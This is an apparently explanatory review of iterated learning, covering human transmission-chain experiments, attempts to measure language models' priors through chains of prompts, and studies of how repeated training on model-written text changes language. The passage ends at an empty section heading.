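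Carr and colleagues (2017) define a language's expressivity as the number of meanings it can express, and its compressibility as the degree to which it can be reduced to small units and rules for combining them. Using a single word for all 27 pictures makes a language as compressible as possible, but the word doesn't distinguish one picture from another. Giving each picture its own unrelated word solves that problem, but the language can then hardly be compressed. A compositional language is both expressive and compressible, because nine parts, three each for colour, shape and movement, are enough to name every picture.

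Kirby has since described structure in behaviour generally as the result of a trade-off between pressures from learning and from use. In a chain with no pressure from use, whatever is easiest to learn can spread even if it is useless to the people who learn it.

Each participant in a chain learns a pattern and then reproduces it, and experiments usually combine these steps. A drawing experiment in *Culture: Copying, Compression, and Conventionality* separated them by removing the learning step from some chains. Learning seemed to cause the rise in compressibility, while reproduction introduced random changes that later participants inherited. This fits the idea that learners' expectations determine the direction in which a chain changes, and that errors in reproduction supply some of the variation.

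### A bias that one learner hardly shows

Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, studied a bias that tests of individual learners can easily miss. Natural languages tend to lose unpredictable variation, so a construction with two interchangeable forms ends up with one. Linguists have often attributed this to children's innate expectations, because adults in laboratory tasks mostly reproduce the variation they hear. If adults hear one form 30 per cent of the time, they use it about 30 per cent of the time, which is called probability matching.

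Thirty students at Berkeley each saw six invented objects ten times. Each object had two invented names, and the split between them ranged from ten and zero for one object to five each for another. The students then chose a name for each object ten times. On average, they chose the rarer name 0.9 times when it had appeared once and 3.6 times when it had appeared three times. When the two names had appeared equally often, they chose each five times. Only six of the 30 students consistently used a single name for each object. This suggests that most adults match probabilities, choosing each name about as often as they saw it.

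Reali and Griffiths then ran the same task with 50 new students in ten chains of five, in which each student's choices set the ratios for the next. By the fourth generation, every student used only one name for each object.

They explained this with a Bayesian learner who estimates what share of the time a name occurs. If the name appeared x times in N examples, the learner's average estimate is

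(x + a) / (N + 2a)

where a is a positive number that describes her prior. If a is 1, she considers every share equally likely in advance. If a is above 1, she expects the two names to be about equally common, and if it is below 1, she expects one of them to dominate. For learners who sample from their posterior, the value that best fitted the students' chains was 0.026.

Suppose one of two names has appeared three times in ten. A learner with a = 0.026 estimates its share at 30 per cent on average, and a learner with a = 1 estimates it at 33 per cent, so an experimenter would struggle to tell them apart. The difference is much larger when one name has appeared ten times and the other never. If each learner then produces ten names, the learner with a = 0.026 has a 98 per cent chance of using only the familiar one, and the learner with a = 1 has a 52 per cent chance. A chain of learners with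 a = 0.026 therefore rarely recovers a name once it has disappeared.

A prior of 0.026 is extreme, although Reali and Griffiths describe this as a weak bias with strong effects. The bias looks weak in a single learner only because ten examples outweigh it.

The researchers also tested whether any chain of this length would lose its variety, regardless of what people expected. They used coins, since most people expect heads and tails to be about equally common. In ten new chains of five, the first participant watched a coin land on one side nine times out of ten. The experimenter arranged this by flipping an ordinary coin and then secretly switching to one with two heads or two tails. Participants then predicted ten more flips, and the next person saw flips in those proportions. Nine of the ten chains moved towards an even split. In the tenth, the first participant predicted ten tails, and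 everyone after her saw only tails and also made extreme predictions, perhaps because they had concluded that the coin was biased.

The experiments also gave some evidence on whether people sample or maximise, meaning that they always use their single best estimate. Sampling predicted each student's next choice of names correctly with a probability of 0.41, compared with 0.30 for maximising. Reali and Griffiths did not test an intermediate rule, in which people favour the best estimate without always choosing it.

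### Is the end point really a prior?

To show that a chain has ended at its learners' prior, researchers need to measure the prior independently of the chain. The line experiment comes closest, because psychologists already had good evidence that people expect rising lines, and the chains mostly ended there. But that evidence only ranked the possible relations and did not give their probabilities, so researchers could use it to predict that the rising line would win, but not that it would win in 28 of 32 chains. The coin experiment had a similar expectation behind it, from everyday experience.

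The alien-language experiment had no independent measure of the learners' priors. In the naming experiment, the estimate of *a* = 0.026 came from the chains themselves, and it fits them imperfectly. Under that prior, at least 45 per cent of chains that start from an even split between two names would still use both after four generations, but none of the students' chains did. Lowering *a* further hardly improves the fit, because a learner with *a* close to zero reproduces the average ratio she has seen, and her chain becomes regular only when chance eliminates one of the names. The students also seem to have done something that the model's priors cannot represent, such as favouring the more common name.

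Chance also makes it harder to interpret regularity at the end of a chain. Reali and Griffiths show that, for learners who use their best estimate, their model is mathematically identical to a standard population genetics model in which a gene variant can disappear by chance. Names could die out in the same way, so people with no preference between regular and irregular use could still produce regular languages, provided that they rarely reintroduced a name that had died out.

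Researchers nevertheless have a practical reason to use chains to measure priors, because people often cannot describe their own expectations. In *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish explored chains as a method for identifying these biases. A participant's responses on one trial generate what that person, or another, sees on the next. A chain can therefore run with a single participant, which saves recruiting dozens of people, but a participant who remembers her earlier answers is no longer a fresh learner with the same prior. The method also depends on people learning roughly as the theorem requires, which researchers can test directly only with biases they have measured in another way.

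A chain's end point can depend on what learners have to talk about, even if their priors are fixed. The original proof assumes that learners' expectations about how often different things happen don't depend on their language. Later theoretical work dropped this assumption and found that the end point then depends on both the prior and the distribution of events. In an experiment with artificial languages, chains of participants converged on different languages depending on how the meanings they saw were structured.

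A short chain is also weak evidence of where a longer one would end up. The chains here ran for five to ten generations. Their results are convincing when chains with very different starting data converge, as most of the line chains did. All eight alien-language chains started from random words, so the experiment could not show whether a chain would abandon a well-structured language for another kind. Some chains barely change from their starting point. Victoria Horner and colleagues had chains of children and chimpanzees learn one of two ways to open a puzzle box. After up to ten learners, the last still used the technique that the experimenters had shown to the first. Kirby and colleagues point out that the task offered only two methods, which worked equally well and were both easy to pass on, so nothing favoured a change.

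Most participants in the studies of lines, names and alien words were university students with more than a decade of reading and writing, and their preference for a rising line may come partly from school mathematics. The theorem allows acquired priors, but with these participants the experiments cannot show that a bias is innate or that people elsewhere share it. Each learner also had only one anonymous teacher and no reason to care about the outcome. When learners have several teachers, as in Smith's simulated populations, the majority can take over regardless of the prior.

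### Cultural attractors

Cultural attractor theory, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber developed in the 1990s, also explains culture by the changes people make when they pass ideas on. An attractor is a possible version that these changes tend to lead towards, so the versions people hold cluster around it. Sperber's example is a retelling of *Little Red Riding Hood* in which the hunter frees the girl from the wolf but the teller forgets the grandmother. Listeners who retell it are likely to put the grandmother back because the story makes more sense with her, so the standard version survives even though individual retellings contain mistakes.

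This resembles a chain that drifts towards its prior, but attractor theorists do not require the pull to come from the learner's mind. Physical surroundings, institutions and practical needs can also make some changes more likely than others. Their view is consistent with the alien language result, where the same kind of learners reached different end points with and without a filter. They also do not claim that versions will occur in proportion to anyone's prior probabilities.

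The theory loses precision in return. An attractor shows only that changes tend in a certain direction, not why, so researchers have to find the cause separately in each case. Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier did this in 2015 for bloodletting, whose popularity as a treatment they attributed to ways of thinking that people share across cultures. The Bayesian account gives a cause and a numerical prediction, so an experiment can more easily prove it wrong.

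### Gossip and stereotypes

In 2006 Alex Mesoudi, Andrew Whiten and Robin Dunbar sent different kinds of information down chains and found that people passed on social information, including gossip about relationships, more accurately and in greater quantity than comparable information about individuals or the physical environment. People seem to be biased in what they remember as well as in how they change it.

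Douglas Martin and colleagues, including Kenny Smith, studied something closer to attitudes in 2014. They gave the first person in each chain random pairings of invented characters with personal attributes, and each later participant learned from what the previous one remembered. The pairings became simpler and easier to learn, and they developed into stereotypes based on categories, so later participants could guess the attributes of characters they had never seen.

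This is evidence that chains can build a social belief out of noise when learners expect members of a group to be alike. It is more limited evidence about values. Participants were trying to remember which attributes went with which characters, which they could do without approving or disapproving of any of them. Neither experiment passed on a moral judgement, such as whether an act is wrong, or tested whether participants' own attitudes changed because of what they learned.

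## Does a language model have a prior, and how can it be measured?

Researchers specify a Bayesian learner's prior, but no one does this for a language model. Its weights determine the probability of every possible next word, and anyone applying Griffiths and Kalish's theorem has to decide what in the model serves as the prior. The answer depends on the model's state when learning begins.

A network with random weights contains no information about language, but it will still learn some patterns more easily than others. Its architecture (how its parts connect) and its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts its weights during training) influence which patterns these are. For a model trained from scratch, these tendencies are the nearest equivalent of a prior, but researchers can rarely say what they are.

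A fine-tuned model's prior is everything that pretraining put into its weights. Before fine-tuning, the base model already assigns high probability to recipes that list their ingredients first and to web forum questions that get several answers.

A model can also learn without any change to its weights. If its prompt, the text it receives as input, contains a few examples of a task, the model will usually continue the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning. Here the prior comes from the weights and any instructions in the prompt.

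Every generation of a restarted chain begins from the same base model, so its prior already reflects human text. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the first model to write like a pirate. If the theorem holds, later generations will lose the pirate style and return to what the base model would have written, which is an imitation of the web pages and books in its pretraining data. If every model in the chain starts from random weights instead, human material reaches later generations only by getting through every bottleneck. The base model's imitation also depends on which texts the developer collected. If the chain restarts from a finished chatbot, its prior also includes the preferences that reinforcement learning added.

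### Sentences from BERT

In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) examined how closely BERT's prior resembles the human text it was trained on. BERT is an older language model that fills gaps in sentences instead of continuing them. They hid a random word in a sentence, had BERT draw a replacement from its probabilities, and repeated this many times. For example, "Food was running short, and winters were colder" might become "time was running short" and then "time was running out". After enough steps, the starting sentence no longer matters, and the chain produces each sentence with roughly the probability that BERT's prior assigns to it.

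Such a chain can get stuck on a phrase like "Papua New Guinea", because no single word is likely to change while the other two stay in place. The researchers therefore gave the chain a small chance of starting again from a blank sentence.

In 5,000 sentences sampled from BERT, the ranking of words by frequency was similar to that in its training text, which came from Wikipedia and a collection of books (correlation 0.75). The sentences had slightly more nouns and fewer verbs and prepositions than the training text, and simple noun phrases seemed to be more common. Some sentences made no sense, such as "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters." The prior mostly resembled human writing in a somewhat simplified form.

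### Feeding a model's estimates back to it

BERT's chains show which sentences a model assigns high probability, but not its priors about the world. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) tests GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with the method that psychologists use on people.

In one task, a program chose an age and asked GPT-4 to predict how long a random man of that age would live. If GPT-4 answered 80, the program drew a new age at random between 1 and 80, to represent a random moment in that man's life. It then asked GPT-4 again with the new age and no record of the earlier exchange. The researchers ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task and took the final predictions as GPT-4's prior.

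The program's random draw stands for the data a speaker produces, and GPT-4's answer stands for the learner's choice of hypothesis. GPT-4's weights never change, so every learner has the same prior, as the theorem requires. Zhu and Griffiths set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 1, so that GPT-4 drew words with the probabilities it had computed. They intended this to make GPT-4 a sampler.

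The experiments used tasks that psychologists had already given to people. GPT-4 estimated lifespans, film takings, the length of poems, the reigns of pharaohs, film running times and baking times for cakes. It also estimated how strongly a protein affects a gene and how often a coin lands heads. The lifespan chains settled after about two rounds, but the chains for film takings took about 11 of the 12 rounds.

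Zhu and Griffiths compared the results with human priors by eye, because they had the human data only as published graphs. For all six everyday quantities, GPT-4's most common values matched people's, though the full distributions sometimes differed. The clearest difference was in the length of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate, apparently because they assume modern lifespans. GPT-4's estimates were more realistic, so a prior learned from human text can differ from what a typical person expects.

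A prior should also predict the model's behaviour outside the chain. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 for new judgements about genes and proteins and compared them with the predictions of Bayesian models that used different priors. The results only weakly support using chains to measure a prior. When the protein could only help to switch the gene on, the prior from the chains gave a correlation of 0.86, against 0.85 for a prior that treats every strength of effect as equally likely. When the protein could only prevent the gene from switching on, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the prior from the chains had a slightly larger average error.

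The researchers then asked GPT-4 about three future events. Its median final answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. In the superhuman AI chains, they gave GPT-4 a year in which human-level AI arrived and asked when superhuman AI would follow. The program then drew the next year for human-level AI at random between 2024 and GPT-4's answer. Nothing indicates that GPT-4's prior relates the two dates in this way, and such a mismatch can move a chain's end point away from the prior.

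### A prior that is not there

In the coin task, GPT-4 received the result of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in the next 100. The program then flipped a coin with the predicted bias ten times and gave GPT-4 the new result for its next prediction. By the end, most chains were close to all heads or all tails, which would mean GPT-4's prior favors coins that almost always land on the same side.

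Zhu and Griffiths considered this similar to human behaviour, but they compared it with Reali and Griffiths's human chains of names for objects, not with the coin chains. Reali and Griffiths's coin chains mostly moved towards an even split.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer an explanation that doesn't require a prior. The model may just repeat the proportion it has last seen, so that after seven heads in ten flips it predicts 70 in 100. The next ten flips would differ a little by chance, and the model would then repeat the new proportion. Once a chain reached ten heads or ten tails, every later set of flips would be the same.

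The average number of heads across many such chains does not change from round to round, so the starting point determines what share of them end at each extreme. If the chains start with three heads in ten, 30 per cent will end with all heads and 70 per cent with all tails. About 60 per cent of chains that start with a fair coin would reach one extreme or the other within the 12 rounds that Zhu and Griffiths used. Chance alone produces this result in a model with no expectations about the coin, even though it looks like a strong expectation of biased coins. Cui and Yu call it a "false prior".

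They also suggest a test in which researchers start chains from different values and compare where they end, because a long chain of samplers loses the influence of its starting value. Cui and Yu did this with six models from 2024, all at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini failed on the coins, since its chains ended at the extremes in roughly the proportions that simple repetition predicts. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B passed, but none of them gave the two-sided pattern that Zhu and Griffiths had found. The Claude models' chains centred on a fair coin, and Llama's leaned towards few heads.

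GPT-4o's chains ended at all heads from nearly every starting point. The model avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could leave all tails but not all heads. The small open model Gemma 2 did the reverse.

All six models passed the lifespan test. A learner that only fitted the data would predict that a man of 50 will die at 50, because meeting him at that age is most probable if he dies then. None of the models did this, so they were using knowledge about how long people live.

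A model that behaves like a sampler on one question can therefore repeat its input on another, so researchers have to run the check separately for each trait they want to measure. Passing the check does not prove that a model samples, since a maximiser with a strong enough prior would also pass. Cui and Yu did not test the version of GPT-4 that Zhu and Griffiths used, so the cause of its one-sided coins remains uncertain.

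### Does in-context learning follow Bayes' rule?

A model that samples may still not weigh evidence as a Bayesian would. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested one consequence of Bayesian learning. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a coin. It can predict the next flip immediately, or it can first make up more flips, add them to its prompt and then predict. The invented flips add no information about the coin, so although a particular set of them may move a Bayesian's prediction up or down, the prediction stays the same on average.

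The researchers tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 this way, with GPT-4 in some of the experiments. When the models made up 25 flips, most stayed within the range that a Bayesian model would produce, though GPT-4 often did not. With 100 flips, deviations became more frequent. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

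In this test, a single learner keeps adding its own output to what it already knows. In iterated learning, each generation is a new learner that starts with the original prior, and the repeated return to that prior moves the chain. A Bayesian learner that updates only on its own output has no reason to drift in any particular direction, so if a language model drifts as its prompt fills with its own text, something other than a prior must be responsible.

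Other researchers defend a Bayesian interpretation. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) trained models on a mixture of tasks in three settings and found that their behaviour matched Bayes-optimal strategies. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the idea to large models, treating in-context learning as inference about hidden concepts behind the text. These results do not contradict Falck and colleagues, who tested general-purpose models over long runs and acknowledge that such models can at best approximate Bayesian learning. But small errors can accumulate along a chain, so an approximation that is accurate enough for one answer may not predict the outcome after fifty generations.

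### The claim that bias grows each round

In their account of language models, Ren and colleagues assume that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian. They divide each generation into three phases. In the imitation phase, a new agent learns from its predecessor's data. In the interaction phase, it applies what it learned to a task, and feedback rules out hypotheses that don't work. In the transmission phase, it produces data for the next agent.

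Ren and colleagues assume that agents are maximisers, and argue that if all agents share a prior, the chain converges on the hypothesis with the highest prior probability among those that survive the interaction phase, or at least on one more probable than its close neighbours. A slight initial preference would therefore become total, whereas a chain of samplers would only reproduce it. They add that a model acts like a maximiser when it continues from examples written by a copy of itself.

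This cannot be true of every maximiser, because some in the two-language example ended with an even split despite a clear preference. The proof also relies on the parallel with expectation-maximisation, for which Griffiths and Kalish had already noted a lack of exact results, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

In the main experiment, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral had to work out which of five objects switch on a light. A rule labelled each object "on", "off" or "undetermined", giving 243 possible rules. The model saw a few examples, wrote down a rule and produced new examples from it for the next generation. Over several generations, the models' probabilities concentrated on very few rules.

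The researchers deliberately created a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding a sentence such as "Turn off the screen after the experiment" to the instructions. The sentence had nothing to do with the light, but it made rules in which the screen was "off" more probable from the start. Chains moved towards those rules faster when the hint was stronger. When the examples gave only weak evidence against those rules, five of the six versions of the prompt led to near certainty that the screen was "off".

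A single irrelevant sentence can change the prior of a prompt chain. Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 to imagine taking part in a psychology experiment in one task, and told it that it was an expert forecaster in another. They therefore measured GPT-4's priors under those instructions, and other wording might have given different ones.

Ren and colleagues also tested the interaction phase, starting from eight examples. In some chains, each agent checked its rule against the original eight before passing anything on, either by its own judgement or with a program that knew the correct answers. The table shows the average number of those eight examples that the final rule explained.

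| Model | No check | Model checks itself | Program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, older version | 4.8 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5, newer version | 5.6 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Mixtral | 5.5 | not tested | 6.5 |

Without a check, the chains lost some of the information in their starting data. The check brings that data back in every generation, so each learner no longer depends only on the previous one.

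In another task, the models invented acronyms without being given a rule. The researchers varied how many of the 20 starting acronyms were common words, from two to ten. When the researchers did not intervene, the share of common words rose from every starting point, and chains that started with four or more ended above 90 per cent. When they passed on only acronyms that were not common words, the share ended between 22 and 50 per cent.

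In the last experiment, which changed the model's weights, Ren and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in repeated rounds. In each round, it wrote several answers to each question, a second model picked the more helpful ones, and training made similar answers more probable. Its answers grew much longer than those of models trained without such rounds. Telling the second model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth.

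The researchers present this as the same amplification of a prior, but it is a continued chain, so each round began with a different prior. The judge may also have introduced the bias, because language models that grade answers tend to favour long ones. The experiment shows that a bias can build up over many rounds of training, but not that it came from the model's prior.

### The telephone game

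In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) looked for attractors, in the tradition of Dan Sperber, rather than assume that language models have priors in the sense that people do. They studied only where a text ends up after passing through many models.

One experiment tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral, on 20 human-written texts. Each model received a text, followed an instruction, and passed the result to a fresh copy of itself, for 50 generations. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. Software measured how toxic (rude or disrespectful), positive, difficult and long each text was.

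For each property, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the starting value. If the line is nearly flat, all texts end near the same value and the attractor is strong. With a slope of *s* and an intercept of *I*, the strength is 1 − *s*, and the attractor is at *I* / (1 − *s*), the value at which a text would end where it started. For example, if the slope for toxicity is 0.1 and the intercept is 0.02, the strength is 0.9 and the attractor is at about 0.02. A very toxic text that starts at 0.8 would end at 0.1, close to the attractor.

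Toxicity had the strongest attractor and fell to almost zero with every model and instruction, though some chains took many generations to get there. The other properties depended more on the model. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with Mixtral. Positivity ended higher when models took inspiration from a text or continued it than when they rephrased it.

Texts converged most strongly when models were asked to continue the previous text and least when they were asked to rephrase it. This fits the Bayesian account, because an instruction to preserve the meaning gives the previous text more weight, relative to the model's expectations, than an open instruction does. But it fits equally well with any other account in which models fill gaps with their own habits.

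After one generation, the texts often looked quite different from those at the end of the chain, so testing a single answer can miss where repeated use leads. Perez and colleagues suggest that the strong pull away from toxicity may come from fine-tuning, since developers train chatbots to avoid toxic text. If so, a chain of chatbots drifts partly towards its developer's choices. Perez and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can move an attractor or change its strength. They caution that a point calculated from a fitted line does not prove that an attractor exists.

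### Newer models

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, repeated the rephrasing task for 50 rounds with models that included Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o-mini. When the models always chose the most probable next word, the chains soon fell into short loops. Qwen2.5 alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", while Llama 3.1, given the same starting sentence, alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". When the models drew words at random instead, they kept producing new sentences for much longer.

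The researchers note that such chains are not guaranteed to meet the theorem's conditions, and the loops violate the condition that rules out fixed cycles. If different sentences lead to different loops, the chain has no single end point, and the starting text affects the output however long the chain runs. Alternating between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model, produced more variety, but some sentences still recurred.

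Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5, debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. When two copies of the same model debated, the conversation moved towards a style characteristic of that model, and repeated runs ended at similar points. The same happened when neither copy had a side to defend. Their score for how well the models' end points separate adds little evidence, because it is defined so that it exceeds their threshold of one even when two models' end points overlap completely.

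When different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku changed little, and its partners shifted towards its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. But a debate is not strictly iterated learning, because both models take part throughout and no new learner has to reconstruct anything.

*Searching for Structure* (2024) comes closer to the experiments with people. Six chains of language models began with random words and ran for eight generations. In each generation, models learned part of an artificial language and passed on their own version. One of the languages marks quantity by its endings, with *-pepi* for two objects and *-pitite* for three. These endings are much like the meaningful word parts that emerged in the filtered alien languages.

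### From prompts to weights

All these chains, except Ren and colleagues' final experiment, used prompts without training the model. This keeps the prior fixed, which makes the chains useful for measuring it, but it also excludes some effects of training. Zhu and Griffiths point out that their method avoids model collapse because no training takes place, so a prompt chain cannot show whether training would cause collapse.

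Ren and colleagues give a reason to expect the same direction of change in both cases. Any method that trains a model on its predecessor's output makes that output more probable, and so favours hypotheses that would produce it. We can infer little from this about how fast the change happens or where it ends. A prompt chain may pass on ten coin flips or a single page, whereas Guo and colleagues passed 50,000 passages between generations when they fine-tuned models on each other's text. Ren and colleagues' theory predicts that bias grows steadily from one generation to the next, but Guo and colleagues did not find this. Compositional structure, for example, did not change in one consistent direction.

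A direct comparison would measure a base model's prior with prompts, run a restarted chain of fine-tuning from the same model, and see whether the chain ends at that prior. None of these studies ran both a prompted chain and a fine-tuning chain with the same model and material.

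## What do repeated rounds of training on model-written text do to language?

The experiment that made model collapse famous retrained the model in every generation, whereas chains of prompts do not. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it write a new data set of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, was 34 for the model trained on the original articles and rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations. Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs* reports that by the ninth generation, a prompt about 14th-century architecture produced a list of types of jackrabbit. When the researchers put a random tenth of the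 original text back into each generation's training data, the models became only slightly worse.

Researchers now treat this result more cautiously. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that catastrophic collapse is often an artefact of replacing all the training data in every generation. They think the more likely danger is that models still reproduce frequent patterns but lose rare material, such as text in languages with little presence online.

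### Two explanations for the same loss

Rare words can disappear from a chain by chance. Suppose a word has one chance in 10,000 of appearing at each position, and a model writes 10,000 words for its successor. The word will be missing from that text 37 per cent of the time, and when it is, a successor trained only on the text cannot learn it. Shumailov and colleagues showed that if each learner copies the frequencies in its data exactly, the chain will eventually produce only one item. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data. Cui and Yu's "false prior" arises in the same way.

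Under this explanation, which needs no prior, the end of the chain depends on the starting data. Comparing chains with different starting points, as Cui and Yu do, can therefore help distinguish this explanation from a drift towards the prior.

The two explanations are harder to separate for real networks. Shumailov and colleagues also list errors that come from the limits of the network and from the training procedure, including structural biases in the algorithm that adjusts the weights. These biases are also part of the learner's prior, so whether a result is evidence for iterated learning over ordinary collapse depends partly on how broadly one defines ordinary collapse.

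### Ten generations of Llama 2 and Mistral

Guo and colleagues looked for changes in language that iterated learning predicts and ordinary collapse does not. They used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two 2023 models with about seven billion weights each. In every generation of their restarted chains, a model produced 50,000 passages by continuing short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on those passages to make the next generation. They ran each condition five times, with ten generations per run.

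They derived five predictions from research on cultural evolution. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2 when every passage went on to the next generation, and whether the researchers think ordinary collapse predicts the same thing.

| Prediction | Result by generation 10 | Does ordinary collapse predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare constructions disappear before common ones, along the same curve as in people | The rarest quarter keeps 32% of its variety, the commonest quarter 88% | The order, but not the curve |
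| Word forms become more regular | The English score rises from 0.62 to 0.87 | Yes |
| Constructions that depend on context disappear before purely grammatical ones | They last until generation 4.2 on average, against 8.7 | Partly |
| Compositional structure rises and then falls | The score goes from 0.41 to 0.47, then to 0.31 | No |
| The spread of word frequencies narrows | The number of different words falls from 28,412 to 14,209 | Yes |

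The figures for constructions come from software that looked for 50 sentence patterns, from simple transitive sentences to rhetorical questions. It made more mistakes with rare patterns, but the researchers calculate that even after a generous correction, the rarest quarter would have kept only about 39 per cent of its variety. Rarer patterns lost more, along a logarithmic curve with a slope of −8.0, compared with −7.2 in human data that Emily Morgan and Roger Levy published in 2016. The similarity is suggestive, but nobody gave people and models the same task.

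The early loss of context-dependent constructions is weaker evidence. Frequent constructions also tended to survive longer (correlation 0.73), so if the context-dependent ones were mostly rare, chance could explain much of the order in which constructions disappeared.

Chance is a poorer explanation for the changes in verbs. By generation 3 the models were writing "wringed" for "wrung", and by generation 10 even "goed" had appeared. Losing rare items would not by itself put "wringed" where human writers mostly use "wrung", so the learners must have contributed something. German and Turkish word forms also became more regular, but Guo and colleagues do not count this regularisation as evidence for iterated learning, because any account in which neural networks prefer simple patterns predicts it.

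The study measured the narrowing of word frequencies with an exponent that describes how steeply frequency drops from the most common words to the rarest, which fell from 1.07 to 0.82. A lower exponent by itself means that a text uses its words more evenly, so the halving of the vocabulary is clearer evidence of narrowing.

### Structure that rises and then falls

The structure score compares pairs of sentences and is high when sentences with similar roles usually have similar grammatical forms. For example, "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The nurse handed a form to the patient" both describe a giver, a thing given and a receiver, and they have the same grammatical form. For LLaMA-2, the score rose from 0.41 in the human starting text to 0.47 in generation 3, then fell to 0.31. Mistral's peaked at 0.48, also in generation 3, and ended at 0.34.

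Guo and colleagues regard this rise and fall in structure as the only result that clearly distinguishes iterated learning from ordinary collapse, which they think can only reduce structure. They explain it by the trade-off between learning and communication seen in the human experiments. Learning first removes irregularities, which increases structure. If nobody needs to communicate, compression then continues until the distinctions that the structure expressed disappear too.

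A score like this can also rise because the text has become more uniform. To check for this, the researchers estimated how many independent dimensions of meaning the sentences covered. The estimate barely changed by generation 3 (12.4 to 12.1). The model's accuracy on a separate test of turning new sentences into logical formulas also rose, from 0.34 to 0.39, before falling to 0.21.

Another possibility is that the early generations only removed noise from messy human text. To test this, the researchers ran chains from an artificial corpus whose grammar had no irregular forms. The score started at 0.52, rose to 0.54 in generation 3 and ended at 0.33. They take the rise as confirmation, but it is only 0.02, while the final scores of the five runs in the main experiment spread over about 0.04. The final score is more informative because two very different starting texts led to almost the same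 value. A prior explains this better than chance does, although texts with the same score can still differ in other ways.

Even a clear rise and fall in structure would not confirm Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, because the theorem does not predict that structure will increase first. The result is relevant to the claim that learning compresses language when there is no pressure to communicate.

### Random and informed filters

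If a need to communicate preserves structure, selecting passages that communicate well should preserve it, while discarding passages at random should not. Guo and colleagues compared passing every passage to the next round of training, passing a random 70 per cent, and passing the 70 per cent that a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored highest. The scores reflected whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements were consistent and whether a summary kept its meaning.

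| LLaMA-2 at generation 10 | No filter | Random filter | Quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure score | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on logical formulas | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Variety of constructions (bits) | 3.14 | 3.21 | 4.28 |
| Regularity of English verbs | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The random filter made no detectable difference, so passing on fewer passages does not explain the effect of the quality filter. When the researchers replaced the larger model with Flan-T5-XL, a grader from a different model family, the structure score ended at 0.47, so the result does not seem to depend on a grader favouring text like its own.

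The quality filter slowed the changes but did not stop them. With the filter, the structure score peaked at 0.51 in generation 5 and fell to 0.48 by generation 10, verbs still became more regular, and the vocabulary shrank to 22,847 words. The grader is only a loose substitute for a person who needs to understand a message. It learned from human text before the chain began, so its choices add information to every generation that the chain might have lost.

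### Is the end point the base model's prior?

The five unfiltered runs ended close together, and Guo and colleagues suggest that their common end point can be read as the model's implicit prior over language. That reading is hard to reconcile with their own figures. If fine-tuned models behaved like Bayesian samplers, a restarted chain should keep returning to the kind of text its base model writes. As they describe the procedure, the unmodified base model writes the first generation's passages, and the chain moved a long way from that text. The structure score fell from 0.43 to 0.31, regularity rose from 0.64 to 0.87, and the number of different words fell from 26,831 to 14,209.

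One likely reason is how the models' text was sampled. The researchers set the temperature to 0.8 and excluded the least probable words at each step, so each model's text exaggerated its preferences before the next model learned from it. At a temperature of 0.5, the structure score ended at 0.24 and regularity at 0.92, compared with 0.37 and 0.81 at a temperature of 1.0. Ten generations may be too few to show whether these chains would eventually converge, since the researchers estimate that the main chain needs about 17 to complete 95 per cent of its change.

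Guo and colleagues claim only an "empirically motivated structural correspondence" with iterated learning, and say it is not a mathematical equivalence. Nobody knows when ordinary fine-tuning resembles drawing a hypothesis from a posterior. Guo and colleagues also warn that with five runs per condition, their 95 per cent intervals would contain the true value only about 82 per cent of the time. They used small models that are several years old and measured constructions and structure only in English.

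### A collapse that came from random numbers

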